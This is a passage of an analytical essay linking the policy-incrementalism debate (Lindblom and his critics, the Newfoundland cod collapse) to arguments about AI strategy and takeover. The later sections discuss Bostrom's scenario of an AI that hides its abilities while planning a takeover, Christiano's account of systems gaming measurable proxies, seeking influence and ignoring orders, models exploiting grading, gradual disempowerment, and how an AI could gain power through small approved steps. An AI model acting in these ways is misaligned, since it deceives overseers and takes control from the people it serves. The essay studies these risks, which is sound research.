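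Mixed scanning is therefore closer to a refinement of the branch method that adds a broader survey. For that survey to work, policymakers must also be able to recognize problems without examining them in detail. Meteorologists can recognize a hurricane by its shape, but a ministry may not know what signs would reveal a failing pension system.

### Undertakings that yield nothing at half size

Dror and Etzioni criticised how officials search for policies, while Schulman (1975), in *Nonincremental Policy Making*, examined the policies themselves. He argued that some undertakings are indivisible, and his main case was crewed space exploration. Political scientists, he argued, usually assume that governments hand out benefits piece by piece, in proportion to need or political power. That assumption fits a road budget, since half the money builds roughly half the roads, but half the money for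 a Moon landing does not produce half of what voters or scientists would value in one.

Such a programme needs a lot of money, organisation and political commitment before it produces anything. NASA's annual spending rose from under $1 billion in 1961 to nearly $6 billion in 1966. A government that had started with a tenth of the programme, and waited for results before paying for the next tenth, would have had little evidence for deciding whether to continue.

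Schulman thought that these programmes were also unstable. They need great public enthusiasm to start, and they tend to decay if it fades because they cannot shrink gracefully. He cited a report in *Science*, published the month after the first moon landing in 1969, that space scientists were resigning from NASA. He also applied the argument to cities, citing the economist William Baumol on urban decay. When better-off residents leave a district, its services and tax revenue decline, and more residents leave. A small renewal grant may have no lasting effect on this spiral, while a large one would reverse it.

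*Incrementalism and Public Policy-Making* gives a good reply. Large departures from existing policy create special problems for the people who carry them out, and they often return to incrementalism as public attention fades. They are more likely to work and to last when long experience has already produced agreement on values and adequate knowledge. Apollo worked but did not last, which fits this reply and Schulman's account of instability about equally well.

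A later Moon programme shows how much a government can spend without reaching a threshold. According to a Harvard Business School account of the International Space Station, NASA began developing large rockets in 2005 for journeys to the Moon and Mars, but progress was slow and costs rose. When President Obama cancelled the programme, a White House science official argued that the $9 billion already spent was no excuse for spending another $50 billion. Schulman's argument explains why the first $9 billion bought so little. It does not show whether another $50 billion would have been enough, and supporters of any failing project can claim that it will succeed with a little more money.

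Some projects also become easier to divide into small steps as people learn more. The Hill's *Boeing’s Starliner saga is actually a NASA policy success* describes how NASA arranged for private companies to carry astronauts to the space station. In 2010 it divided $50 million among five companies to work on technologies and concepts, and did not expect a complete vehicle. Several rounds later it chose SpaceX and Boeing to build different spacecraft for the same job. This is close to the branch method, but it came after half a century of human spaceflight, when the space station was already in orbit.

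### Lustick's four propositions

Indivisibility is one of four conditions that Lustick (1980), in *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism*, used to explain when the method becomes less useful. He drew them from the logic of muddling through itself, so Lindblom could not dismiss them as the demands of a believer in comprehensive planning:

- The environment contains thresholds or sharp discontinuities, so that a small change can have a sudden large effect.
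- Officials cannot break the decision into manageable pieces, as with some large weapons purchases.
- They lack the resources for trial and error.
- One set of actors has disproportionate control over the decision.

Thresholds are the most serious problem for incrementalism, because they make the evidence from earlier steps misleading. Suppose a lake can absorb 100 tonnes of fertiliser runoff a year and fills with algae above that. A government that doesn't know the limit follows Lindblom's advice, letting runoff rise from 50 tonnes by 10 tonnes a year and inspecting the water after each increase. Officials find nothing wrong in the first five inspections, and grow more confident with each one. At the sixth, they find the lake full of algae, and cutting runoff back to 100 tonnes may not clear it.

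The resource condition matters because people can learn from a trial only if they can survive the error and have the resources to try again. Lindblom's 1965 example of a reversible decision was a traffic engineer who tries to relieve congestion by making streets one-way, a few at a time, and can change the signs back if traffic gets worse. Unequal control matters because Lindblom relied on other parties to repair what a decision-maker overlooks, and they can't do that if one party can ignore them.

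These conditions also complicate his claim that complexity favours small steps. Lustick used them to explain why relatively centralised, planned organisations develop in some complex environments. *Lindblom's lament* reports that the political scientists Michael Howlett and M. Ramesh went further in 2003, holding that incrementalism best suited relatively simple problems on which decision-makers face tight constraints.

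However, Lustick's claim was about relative usefulness, so large steps can still fail under conditions that make small steps worse. The government with the lake would gain nothing from a bold plan based on the wrong limit. It needs to know roughly where the limit is, and a much better analyst might work that out from the chemistry before anyone tested it. The same analyst could do little about unequal control, and might make it worse by working for the dominant party.

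### A fishery close to collapse

The critics disagree about what should replace muddling through, but they largely agree on when to distrust it: when continuing roughly as before would be intolerable, when results arrive late or mislead, when a partial effort achieves little, and when a mistake would be too harmful to bear and impossible to undo. *Lindblom's lament* mentions the collapse of a cod fishery, which meets most of these conditions, and doubts that any measured, incremental response could be adequate.

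Canada's northern cod fishery, off Newfoundland, is the best-known example. The government cut the annual catch limit in steps, from about 266,000 tonnes in 1988 to about 190,000 in 1991. Its scientists had advised a far deeper cut, to 125,000 tonnes, for 1989. The remaining cod gathered in dense shoals, so trawlers kept finding fish and their catches showed little sign of the decline. Inshore fishermen had been complaining of poor catches since the mid-1980s. In July 1992 the government closed the fishery, putting roughly 30,000 people out of work, and the closure lasted more than thirty years.

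An adviser following the branch method in 1989 would have told the minister to trim the limit, watch the catches and listen to the complaints, which is roughly what the government did. Dror would have rejected that advice because present results were no longer tolerable, so his first condition wasn't met, and he would have looked for a new policy. Schultze would have wanted to establish the facts about the stock and the cost of supporting fishing towns through a closure before anyone bargained over the limit, but he would probably have left the final decision to the bargaining.

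Etzioni would have surveyed the whole region cheaply, including the inshore catches, and then studied closely any area where the survey showed trouble. He would have treated closure as the fundamental decision and the yearly rules on boats and nets as incremental ones. Schulman would have asked whether the cod needed a minimum number of spawning fish to recover, in which case a partial closure might have achieved almost nothing. Lustick would have pointed to the same threshold and added that the minister had no second cod stock to experiment on.

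So all of them except Schultze would have leaned towards a large early cut, and Schultze might well have joined them once he saw the figures. Lindblom would also have had one good reason to join them. He valued small steps largely because people can correct them, and in 1989 the drastic policy was easier to correct. A minister who closed the fishery and turned out to be wrong could have reopened it the following spring, after a lost season and a great deal of anger.

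## Whether superior intelligence wins at long-range strategy: the opposing views

A better analyst could probably have warned Canada's minister about the cod, because much of the evidence existed in 1989 and the collapse was only a few years away. Planning a company's rise or a country's economy over twenty years is much harder, and writers on AI disagree about how much intelligence helps. Some think the world becomes unpredictable so quickly that a superhuman planner would soon do little better than a competent person. Others think such a planner would be most dangerous in long-range strategy.

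### An AI engineer and an AI chief executive

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in detail that superior intelligence adds little to long-range strategy. They accepted that AI would surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science. For the sake of argument, they also assumed a system far better than all humans today in many fields, but they doubted that it would be far better at leading a company or a country.

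Their case depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. A goal is short-term if people can judge the finished product on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design or a piece of software. It is long-term if nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. Choosing shares to maximise next week's return is short-term, while raising a company's market value over a decade is long-term. Taking over the world is also long-term, and they thought it might require founding many companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret.

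Barak and Edelman thought that an AI with long-term goals would have to beat humans who had short-term AIs of their own, working as engineers, hackers and analysts, rather than the unaided humans that people who worry about such a takeover often picture. The AI could win only if, in several key domains, AIs without long-term goals were so much less useful that any country or firm relying on them fell badly behind.

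Barak and Edelman imagined two firms. In one, a human chief executive takes advice from an AI that can simulate the effects of a decision but has to explain how the decision would improve something measurable. It might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. In the other, an AI runs the company by a strategy that has no short explanation and whose early steps may look like mistakes. Similarly, a chess program sometimes sacrifices its queen because it has found a good answer to every possible reply, and the only full explanation is an enormous tree of moves. The second firm's board would have to take the whole plan on trust, since the benefits come only if the firm sees it through. Barak and Edelman expected sensible boards to refuse, and they saw little or no evidence that such plans would work.

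The human-led firm follows something close to Lindblom's branch method, while the AI-led firm, like a comprehensive planner, relies on a large theory that nobody can test in parts.

The two kinds of work are less distinct than the essay's argument requires. One reader replied that scientists also follow long programmes with no early proof of their value. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology, and it was not at all obvious that the outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. An AI that is very good at research may therefore need some of the skills that Barak and Edelman reserve for chief executives.

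They also thought that developers would struggle to train an AI for long-range planning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out sequences of actions and learns from a reward that may arrive only at the end. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, about 36 per cent of attempts at a 20-step task would reach the reward, but fewer than 1 per cent would at a 100-step task. A company also can't rerun a merger the way a chess program can go back to an earlier position and try again. This argument has held up less well than the rest of the essay. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train AI agents for long tasks, though they have had most success where they can reset the task and score the result, as in programming.

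### How far better measurements extend a forecast

The essay's main reason for doubting the AI chief executive is chaos. Barak and Edelman used the word loosely, for systems in which small initial differences grow until prediction fails. Past that point, a sophisticated model does no better than a simple rule of thumb, such as the seasonal average. Their main example was weather forecasting, where heavy computation improves forecasts days to weeks ahead, and they thought economic forecasting was much the same.

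The arithmetic behind this is simple. Call the error in today's measurements *e*, and suppose it doubles every period. After *n* periods the error is *e* × 2ⁿ. If a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches *E*, it lasts for

*n* = log₂(*E* / *e*) periods.

The table shows what happens to a planner that starts with an error of 1 per cent of the useless level and then improves its measurements.

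| Precision of the starting measurements | Periods before the forecast is useless |
|---|---|
| Error at 1 per cent of the useless level | 6.6 |
| A thousand times more precise | 16.6 |
| A million times more precise | 26.6 |

If an error doubles every period, each thousandfold gain in precision extends a forecast by only about ten periods, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024.

Seeing ten doubling periods further means seeing about three weeks further if errors double every two days, and half a century further if they double every five years. Half a century would be enough to win most political contests. Barak and Edelman gave no doubling time for business or politics, so for those fields their argument remains an analogy with the weather. Even a short extension can matter in a conflict, though. In the first two rows of the table, the better planner sees two and a half times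 as far as its rival.

However, greater intelligence may not improve precision much, because some of the starting error comes from facts that nobody collected. Where data are the constraint, the table overstates how well a superhuman planner would do.

### What Swedish test scores say about leaders

Barak and Edelman expected human careers to show the same pattern, with less reward for raw mental skill in jobs that require looking further ahead. They took figures from a study by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, who had Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance examinations.

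| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
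| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |

Every group of leaders scored lower on average than every group of professionals, but earned more. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean, and they plainly don't. They find it hard to believe that companies are making a mistake by not hiring cleverer people, given what companies pay their leaders.

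The same table also contains some evidence for the other side. Among chief executives, average scores rise with firm size, from 5.8 to 6.7, and so does pay.

We would also expect low average scores if intelligence were only one of several traits that matter. Suppose success as a chief executive depends equally on ten unrelated traits, including intelligence, and boards choose people three standard deviations above average on the ten combined. Their intelligence would average 3/√10, or about 0.95, standard deviations above the mean, which is close to the figure for large Swedish firms. More intelligence would still help each of them. So the scores are decent evidence that intelligence isn't enough to make a leader, but weak evidence that more of it wouldn't help. Because they only measure people, they provide no evidence about minds outside the human range.

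Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, raised a related objection in a reply to the essay. She argued that test scores stop being informative near the top, where different people are gifted in different ways, and asked whether the essay meant to deny that business acumen, charisma and military genius exist. Barak answered that talent is real but depends on fit. His examples were Steve Jobs, who made Apple the world's largest company but failed with NeXT, and Abraham Lincoln, who might not have handled the cold war. Kosoy replied that anyone could tell such a story about a mathematician who proved one great theorem and got nowhere with another, and that a large enough gap in talent still produces lopsided results. She seems right about the effect of a large gap, although Barak's examples are a reason to doubt that an AI's success at running one company would carry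 over to the next.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can stop a capable system from becoming powerful by auditing and monitoring it, restricting its access, and installing automatic cut-offs. They also expect organisations to try a system out on minor decisions before trusting it with major ones.

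The essay predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. It predicts the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor base both predictions on what they call irreducible error, the error that remains because the events involve chance. Nobody can do better than chance at predicting a fair coin toss, and they think good human forecasters are already near the equivalent limit for elections.

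Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, objected that life on the African savannah never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answered that they meant trained people with fairly simple tools, not unaided brains. They argue that such people can forecast nearly as well as is possible, because forecasting doesn't benefit from enormous amounts of calculation as chess does. The limit can also move, since better polling allows better forecasts. Allowing tools makes the prediction easier to defend, but it also makes any test result easier to dispute, because someone has to decide which tools are simple. The best AI forecasters were about level with the best humans in 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are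 Here*, while *AI is Not Normal Technology* counts both predictions as already falsified or soon to be.

Even if the prediction about forecasting holds, it may have little bearing on strategy, because a strategist has to change what happens, not just estimate it. Two campaign managers can agree that an election is evenly matched, and one of them can still be much better at winning it.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their prediction about persuasion to getting people to act against their self-interest, because many tests of persuasion require little sacrifice from participants. In one, participants who were persuaded gave up a £20 bonus, which went to charity, and people often give to charity without any persuasion. But an AI with a large goal could do a great deal by offering people what they already want. In Lindblom's example, a senator won over a free-spending colleague with facts that served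 the colleague's own aims. Kosoy pointed out to Barak that an AI could work behind a human front man, and that plenty of people would volunteer if it made them rich.

Barak and Edelman also doubted that greater intelligence helps much with persuasion, remarking that it is of limited use in getting a dog to give up its bone. One critic replied that people are much better at this than another dog would be, because they can distract the dog or offer it something it likes more.

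The distinction between an AI adviser and an AI chief executive may also be hard to maintain. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* describes an interview in which Narayanan imagined that chief executives could let AI systems make most or all of the big decisions in running a company. The human would keep the title, and the board might still feel that it had not trusted a machine.

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a self-improving AI would still face obstacles outside its own design, but they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement arrived. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, made this condition part of the main argument, saying that the framework is correct unless and until there is some discontinuity, for example through self-improvement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing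 quadrant in responses to AI*, still expected the speed of human and organisational change to hold back social transformation more than the progress of capabilities does.

None of these arguments draws on the debate over incrementalism. Barak and Edelman refer to weather forecasting, theoretical computer science and Philip Tetlock's research on forecasters, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites research on how technologies spread and legal scholarship on managing risk, but neither essay cites anything by Lindblom, Simon or their critics. The Knight essay still reaches several of Lindblom's positions. It predicts that AI will often need experiments on real people and organisations to improve economic policy, and that the burden on society will limit how fast anyone can run them. It recommends that policymakers prefer measures that people with very different values can accept,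 and that they prepare for harms they can't foresee. Computer scientists reached these views by studying software and its adoption, which mildly supports Lindblom. But neither essay uses the long record of how governments' plans turned out, which would be more direct evidence.

### Bostrom's strategist

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave long-range planning a much larger role. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he listed six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI might develop. One is strategising, which Barak and Edelman summarise as the ability to make long-term plans for distant goals. The others are hacking, social manipulation, technology research, economic productivity and intelligence amplification (improving AI systems).

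In Bostrom's takeover scenario, an AI that excels at intelligence amplification improves itself and so acquires the other five skills. It then uses strategising to develop a robust plan and conceals its abilities while it prepares. He expected the plan to have no flaw so obvious that people today could foresee its failure. Strategising is decisive in this account because it directs the other skills. For example, an AI that can break into a bank still has to work out what to do with the money, whom it must avoid alarming, and how long to stay hidden.

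Bostrom did not show how well such a plan would survive surprises, so the chaos argument applies to it. But the argument is weaker against a robust plan than against a queen sacrifice, because a robust plan works across many possible futures and its author doesn't need to know which will occur. Barak and Edelman mostly criticize elaborate strategies that depend on long branching sequences of moves and counter-moves. If those strategies work as badly as the essay maintains, Bostrom's AI would have no reason to choose one. One reader of the essay remarked that an AI with no advantage at long plans would make short ones, in areas where it was strongest, such as breaking into computer networks.

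### What remains predictable

Kosoy first objected that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory, whose usual results concern systems that stay within bounds. Temperatures in London vary within a limited range, so a forecast for more than a few weeks ahead can do no better than the seasonal average. Wealth and technology, by contrast, have kept growing over long periods and have no ceiling on any scale that matters to a planner. Physics must eventually stop that growth, but Kosoy thought humanity was far enough from the limit to leave an AI ample room to plan better than people do.

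Barak replied that such a system splits into two parts. One is predictable and may well keep growing, but a fairly simple baseline describes it best. The other is chaotic and amounts to noise in the long run. He added that complicated rules are generally more sensitive to noise, and cited theorems about Boolean functions, which turn a string of yes-or-no inputs into a single yes or no. Kosoy said she would look into the theorems, but found the claim suspect unless he could make it more rigorous.

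Barak's answer is a good one if the task is forecasting. Anyone can extend a growth curve, and a superhuman mind might not do it much better. A planner, however, wants to grow faster, and compounding magnifies small advantages as well as the small errors that ruin long forecasts. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and one grows by 10 per cent a year while the other grows by 7. After 25 years the first is twice as large as the second. Its managers can achieve this without predicting any recessions if they make somewhat better decisions in most years, and they can judge each decision fairly soon.

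Barak and Edelman could answer that a human firm with AI engineers and advisers would make those better decisions too. This is probably their best argument, and it doesn't depend on chaos.

Kosoy's second objection was that a planner can start with whatever changes slowly, deciding about the long run first and working back to the short run. Because events happen at different speeds, she suggested treating the state each fast process settles into as something that steers the slower ones. Someone choosing a site for a new port, for example, could start from the coastline and the growth of nearby cities, which change over decades. Shipping companies will adjust their routes over several years once the port exists, and the planner doesn't need to know which ships will dock on a given morning thirty years from now. The procedure resembles Etzioni's mixed scanning. It can go badly wrong because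 slow things sometimes change fast. London's old docks, for example, had closed by the early 1980s, after shipping containers came into use in the 1950s.

The doubling calculation also leaves out revision, because it assumes that the planner measures the world only once. If the planner in the table's first row took new measurements every period, its error would grow from 1 per cent to 2 and then fall back to 1, however long the project lasted. A hundred-period plan would need a rough sense of direction and a chance to correct course, rather than a hundred-period forecast. This is close to Lindblom's branch method with a distant goal added. Chaos is a strong objection to a strategy that succeeds only if a fixed sequence is completed, but a much weaker one to a strategy that the planner keeps changing. However, new measurements are useful only while there is still time to act on them, and they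 came too late for the northern cod.

Barak and Edelman care most about the contest between a long-term AI and people assisted by short-term AIs. Kosoy doubted that people could get full value from such assistants, because many tasks are hard to specify. Barak answered that hacking, at least, is fairly well specified. People catalogue and score security flaws, and anyone can check whether an attack works. Kosoy admitted that hacking was a bad example for her case, but she pointed out that a proof of a program's security holds only if its assumptions about the hardware are true. She also asked how anyone would verify that a country's biological defences were foolproof. Barak expected attackers and defenders to keep countering each other with better tools, without necessarily shifting the balance between them.

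They also disagreed about whether short-term AIs would remain short-term. Kosoy thought that training on short tasks might produce a system with distant aims of its own, just as evolution selected people for reproduction but produced people who want many other things. Barak called this a very interesting technical question and proposed a definition that might help settle it. People could list measures of success that they can check in the short run and that tend to accompany long-run success. A strategy would be purely long-term if no combination of progress on those measures could explain it.

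By that definition, a strategic AI might gain a great deal of power without using a long-term strategy. If it earned more money, won more customers and gained access to more systems every month, it would be making progress on measures that any board can understand. The chaos argument gives little reason to expect such an AI to fail. But the human-led firm could do the same, and its board would find it easier to trust the person in charge.

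## How an AI could reach large goals by small steps

An AI that gained power a little at a time would be acting much as Lindblom advised officials to act. Lindblom answered the charge that his approach favors inertia by arguing that quick small steps can add up to a drastic change. If he is right, an AI's habit of taking small steps would not be a safeguard by itself.

### Small changes that compound

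How fast a policy changes depends on the size of each step and on how often someone takes one. Suppose two cities each charge drivers £10 to enter the centre. The first raises its charge by 25 per cent in a single reform, to £12.50, and leaves it there for the rest of the year. The second raises its charge by 1 per cent every week. After a year the second city's charge is

£10 × 1.01⁵² ≈ £16.78,

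which is about 68 per cent higher than at the start. It overtakes the first city's charge in week 23, and no single increase is more than 17 pence. Even if the second city acted only every other week, it would finish the year at about £12.95.

Lindblom argued that small steps can come often because a modest proposal stirs up less antagonism than a drastic one, so it takes less time to pass. Few drivers would campaign against a 10 pence increase in a charge. Most governments still couldn't change a charge every week, because each change needs notice, consultation and perhaps a vote. An AI would face the same delays wherever a step required someone's approval. It might move much faster on matters that people had already handed over to it, such as setting prices, ordering supplies or deciding which applications an office reads first.

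### Reform by indirection

Lindblom also observed that important changes often happen indirectly and surprise many of the participants. A reformer may achieve in steps a change that a legislature would reject as a single proposal.

The history of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, partly bears this out. President Truman asked Congress for national health insurance in 1945, and Congress refused. Some of the plan's supporters then worked for hospital insurance for people over 65, hoping it would be a first step towards insuring everyone. It became law as part of Medicare in 1965, and Congress added some disabled people in 1972. The supporters' indirect approach produced a very large programme, but one that has never come close to insuring everyone.

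An AI could produce the same kind of surprise without misleading anyone about any step. People might approve each change on its merits but never get the chance to say whether they wanted the combined result.

### A method that suits machines

Bendor thought Lindblom's 1959 article had lost its intellectual influence in public administration and that scholars in the field had misunderstood it. He read it as applied theory, meant to help people solve hard policy problems. The theory's components are still used in computing, often combined with optimisation.

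Training a neural network illustrates the combination. Engineers start with billions of adjustable numbers and measure how badly the network performs on a batch of examples. A program then calculates which small change to each number would reduce the error fastest, makes the change, and repeats the process many times. The steps are small, as in the branch method, and nobody designs the finished network in advance, but the calculation that chooses the direction of each step is one of the comprehensive planner's tools.

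Trial and error works partly because engineers can score each trial and reset it, as they can with programming tasks. An AI trying to reform a pension system would have neither advantage, because the results might take decades, people would disagree about what counted as an error, and nobody could undo the effects on pensioners.

An AI would do best at reaching large goals by small steps where results come quickly and are easy to count, as with prices, advertisements and fundraising letters. It could run thousands of trials at once, share the lessons among its copies, and read more feedback than any office could, so it would learn much faster than Lindblom's traffic engineer does from his one-way streets.

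### Getting what people can measure

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, based an account of AI catastrophe on this unevenness. His essay *What failure looks like* (2019) uses the example of a voter, Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whichever works. Trial and error is much less use for helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Christiano argued that machine learning will widen the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't.

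The first half of the essay describes how this gap could affect society. A police force that aims to reduce complaints and make people feel safe could eventually do so by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. Companies pursue profit, which at first roughly tracks what they do for customers but later doesn't. For a while, people notice such problems and fix them by choosing better measures or adding restrictions. As the whole system grows more complex, the fixes become too difficult for people to work out by reasoning and must also be found by trial and error, again aimed at something measurable. People may be getting richer all this time, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

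Lindblom defended small steps by arguing that policymakers would see the results of each measure and correct their mistakes. An AI that improved the reported results rather than the real ones would be a serious problem for this defence. Officials who watched the reported results carefully would learn the wrong lesson, and the watchdog groups that Lindblom relied on might be reading the same reports.

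In the second half of the essay, some AI systems do have a large goal, which is to gain influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and performing well is a good way to gain influence, so training could favour systems that seek it. Christiano said he didn't know how often this would happen. He was somewhat reassured that training modifies successful systems gradually, because a system might settle into doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to seek influence well.

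If such systems did spread, he expected them to be useful and well behaved until society could no longer recover from many of them failing together. A war or natural disaster might then set off a rapid collapse. He also described a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. In both cases, a very large change could follow years of small steps. No system needs a master plan for this, because many systems could respond separately to the same change in circumstances.

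Reviewers' notes published with the essay praise it but repeat other readers' complaint that it has few concrete details. The criticism is fair, because Christiano explained why measures diverge from the aims they are meant to track, a problem familiar from human institutions, but did not estimate how quickly this would happen or how much people could repair. He himself remarked that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be unlikely.

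His more recent warnings are about faster change. In November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue goals of their own and people who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen facing the US military. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he put the risk over the following year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He was particularly worried about a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems quickly produce much better ones.

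Christiano had allowed for this in his 2019 essay. He wrote that if progress were fast enough, he would expect something closer to the usual picture of a sudden takeover, with the same basic problems arising inside one laboratory instead of across the world. His 2026 warning therefore only weakly supports the slow version of his account. A laboratory that improved its systems every day could take a year's worth of steps before a legislature next met. The mechanism he describes has changed less than the speed. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports Christiano's concern that training rewards high scores rather than real help, and that models are learning to exploit the grading.

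### Gradual disempowerment

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even without a sudden jump in what AI can do. It examines the economy, culture and the state, which people influence in two ways. People control these systems openly, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over the work, the second kind of influence weakens, and the first may weaken with it.

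A government that raises most of its revenue from wages has a strong reason to keep its people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from automated companies instead, that reason would weaken, and the companies' wishes would count for more. The companies could also fund the news and entertainment that shape how people vote. Humanity could lose influence this way without anyone wanting it to. Partisan mutual adjustment protects people only while they have something the other parties need.

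*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes institutions that hand one consequential decision after another to automated systems because those systems seem more capable or reliable. Each transfer may be reasonable, but together they weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change objectives. This could happen even while people remain numerous and prosperous.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, gives the most detailed criticism. Its main objection is that the convincing versions of the story either require AI systems that don't do what people want or leave a few people in charge, rather than nobody. Human wages may disappear, but some people will still own the companies and the machines, and governments could tax whatever the AI systems earn. AI may produce most culture, but people with money will decide which of it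 succeeds. The critic finds it especially hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose power if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. The critic guesses that such an outcome is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

The usual reply is based on competition between groups made up of people and AI systems. One group might tell its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, while a rival adds the condition that its people must stay in charge. If the condition puts the rival at any disadvantage, the first group wins, and its people may no longer control it. But this reply's strength depends on how large the disadvantage is and how fiercely the groups compete. A small number of leaders who could all see the danger might well agree to limit the competition, as the critic expects.

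The critic seems right that total disempowerment needs more explanation than the concentration of power does, at least if AI systems reliably serve their owners. The difference between the two outcomes might be slight for an ordinary citizen. The two sides disagree mostly about who would hold power at the end, and both accept that a series of market and political decisions could transfer an enormous amount of it without a coup.

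### What can stop the steps from adding up

Gradual change leaves time to respond, as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues. It says that people will understand these problems much better as they unfold and can use AI to help solve them. Whether people notice the change depends partly on what they compare. In the city with the weekly increases, a driver who compares this week's charge with last week's finds a rise of 1 per cent, while one who compares it with last year's finds 68 per cent. An official who compared an AI's current authority with its authority on a fixed starting date would be more likely to see how much it had grown.

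Correcting failures well can also deprive people of warnings. Christiano feared that if people promptly fixed every small failure, they might never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to make them act on the underlying problem. People can also notice a change too late to undo it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of regaining it. By this standard, whether people can still reverse earlier steps matters more than how small each new step is.

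The simple calculation ignores the fact that other parties adjust too. Suppose drivers' groups fight every increase in the second city and win back 0.6 per cent each week through discounts and exemptions. The charge then ends the year at about £12.27, lower than in the city with one large reform. Small steps lose much of their advantage if they provoke steady resistance, though Lindblom favoured them because he thought they usually provoke less.

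In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a sociological critique of gradual scenarios, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues leave out most of this resistance. Their account includes only feedback that makes the problem worse, so people appear in it largely as onlookers. Jedlička expects AI to divide society into groups that depend on it and groups that it harms, and thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could set off a major conflict. His precedents include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

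These examples make a passive public unlikely, but they don't show that resistance would succeed. The writers won limits on how studios could use AI, while the Luddites failed to stop the machines, and Jedlička concedes that such revolts often had only a short-lived direct impact. He also points out that Europe, China and the United States govern AI differently, so a change that goes ahead in one place may stall in another. Christiano expected states that really slowed down to fall behind economically and militarily. That would pressure them to lift their restrictions, unless the leading countries slowed down together.

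Some goals, like Schulman's Moon landing, also have thresholds. An AI trying to eradicate a disease could raise vaccination rates by a percentage point a year and still see outbreaks until nearly everyone was immune. It would need to keep its supporters patient and willing to fund the work for years while the disease kept returning.

Finally, an actor who keeps adjusting to others may lose its original aim. Consider an AI that wants to remove cars from a city centre and proposes only what shopkeepers and commuters will accept. It might begin with a bus lane, add a car park to satisfy the shops, and widen a road to reach the car park. After ten years the centre might have more traffic than before, even though everyone agreed to every step. An AI with a fixed goal and a good memory would be less likely than a changing coalition of politicians to forget its aim, but it would still have to refuse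 some popular steps, and it would lose support each time. An AI that learned its values from people's reactions might come to want more parking instead of fewer cars.

This last difficulty applies to a strategic AI because such an AI has a goal it could fail to reach. It does not protect against the outcomes that Christiano and Kulveit et al. describe, because those could happen without anyone aiming for them.

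## When local search beats wide search: formal models

The city that gained traffic after ten years of agreed steps is an invented case, and a defender of Lindblom could easily invent another in which the steps worked. Much of the debate over incrementalism consisted of competing examples like these. A formal model at least makes the disagreement easier to locate, because its builder has to state what the options are, how they affect one another and how badly officials misjudge them. Anyone who rejects the result then has to say which assumption is wrong.

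### What Bendor derived

By the 1990s research on incrementalism had gone dormant, which Bendor (1995) blamed on arguments that had proved "frustratingly inconclusive." In *A Model of Muddling Through*, he tried to revive the subject by turning several of Lindblom's claims into mathematics. Lindblom had held that officials gain by returning to the same problem repeatedly and by having several decision-makers work on it, and that they should search close to present policy.

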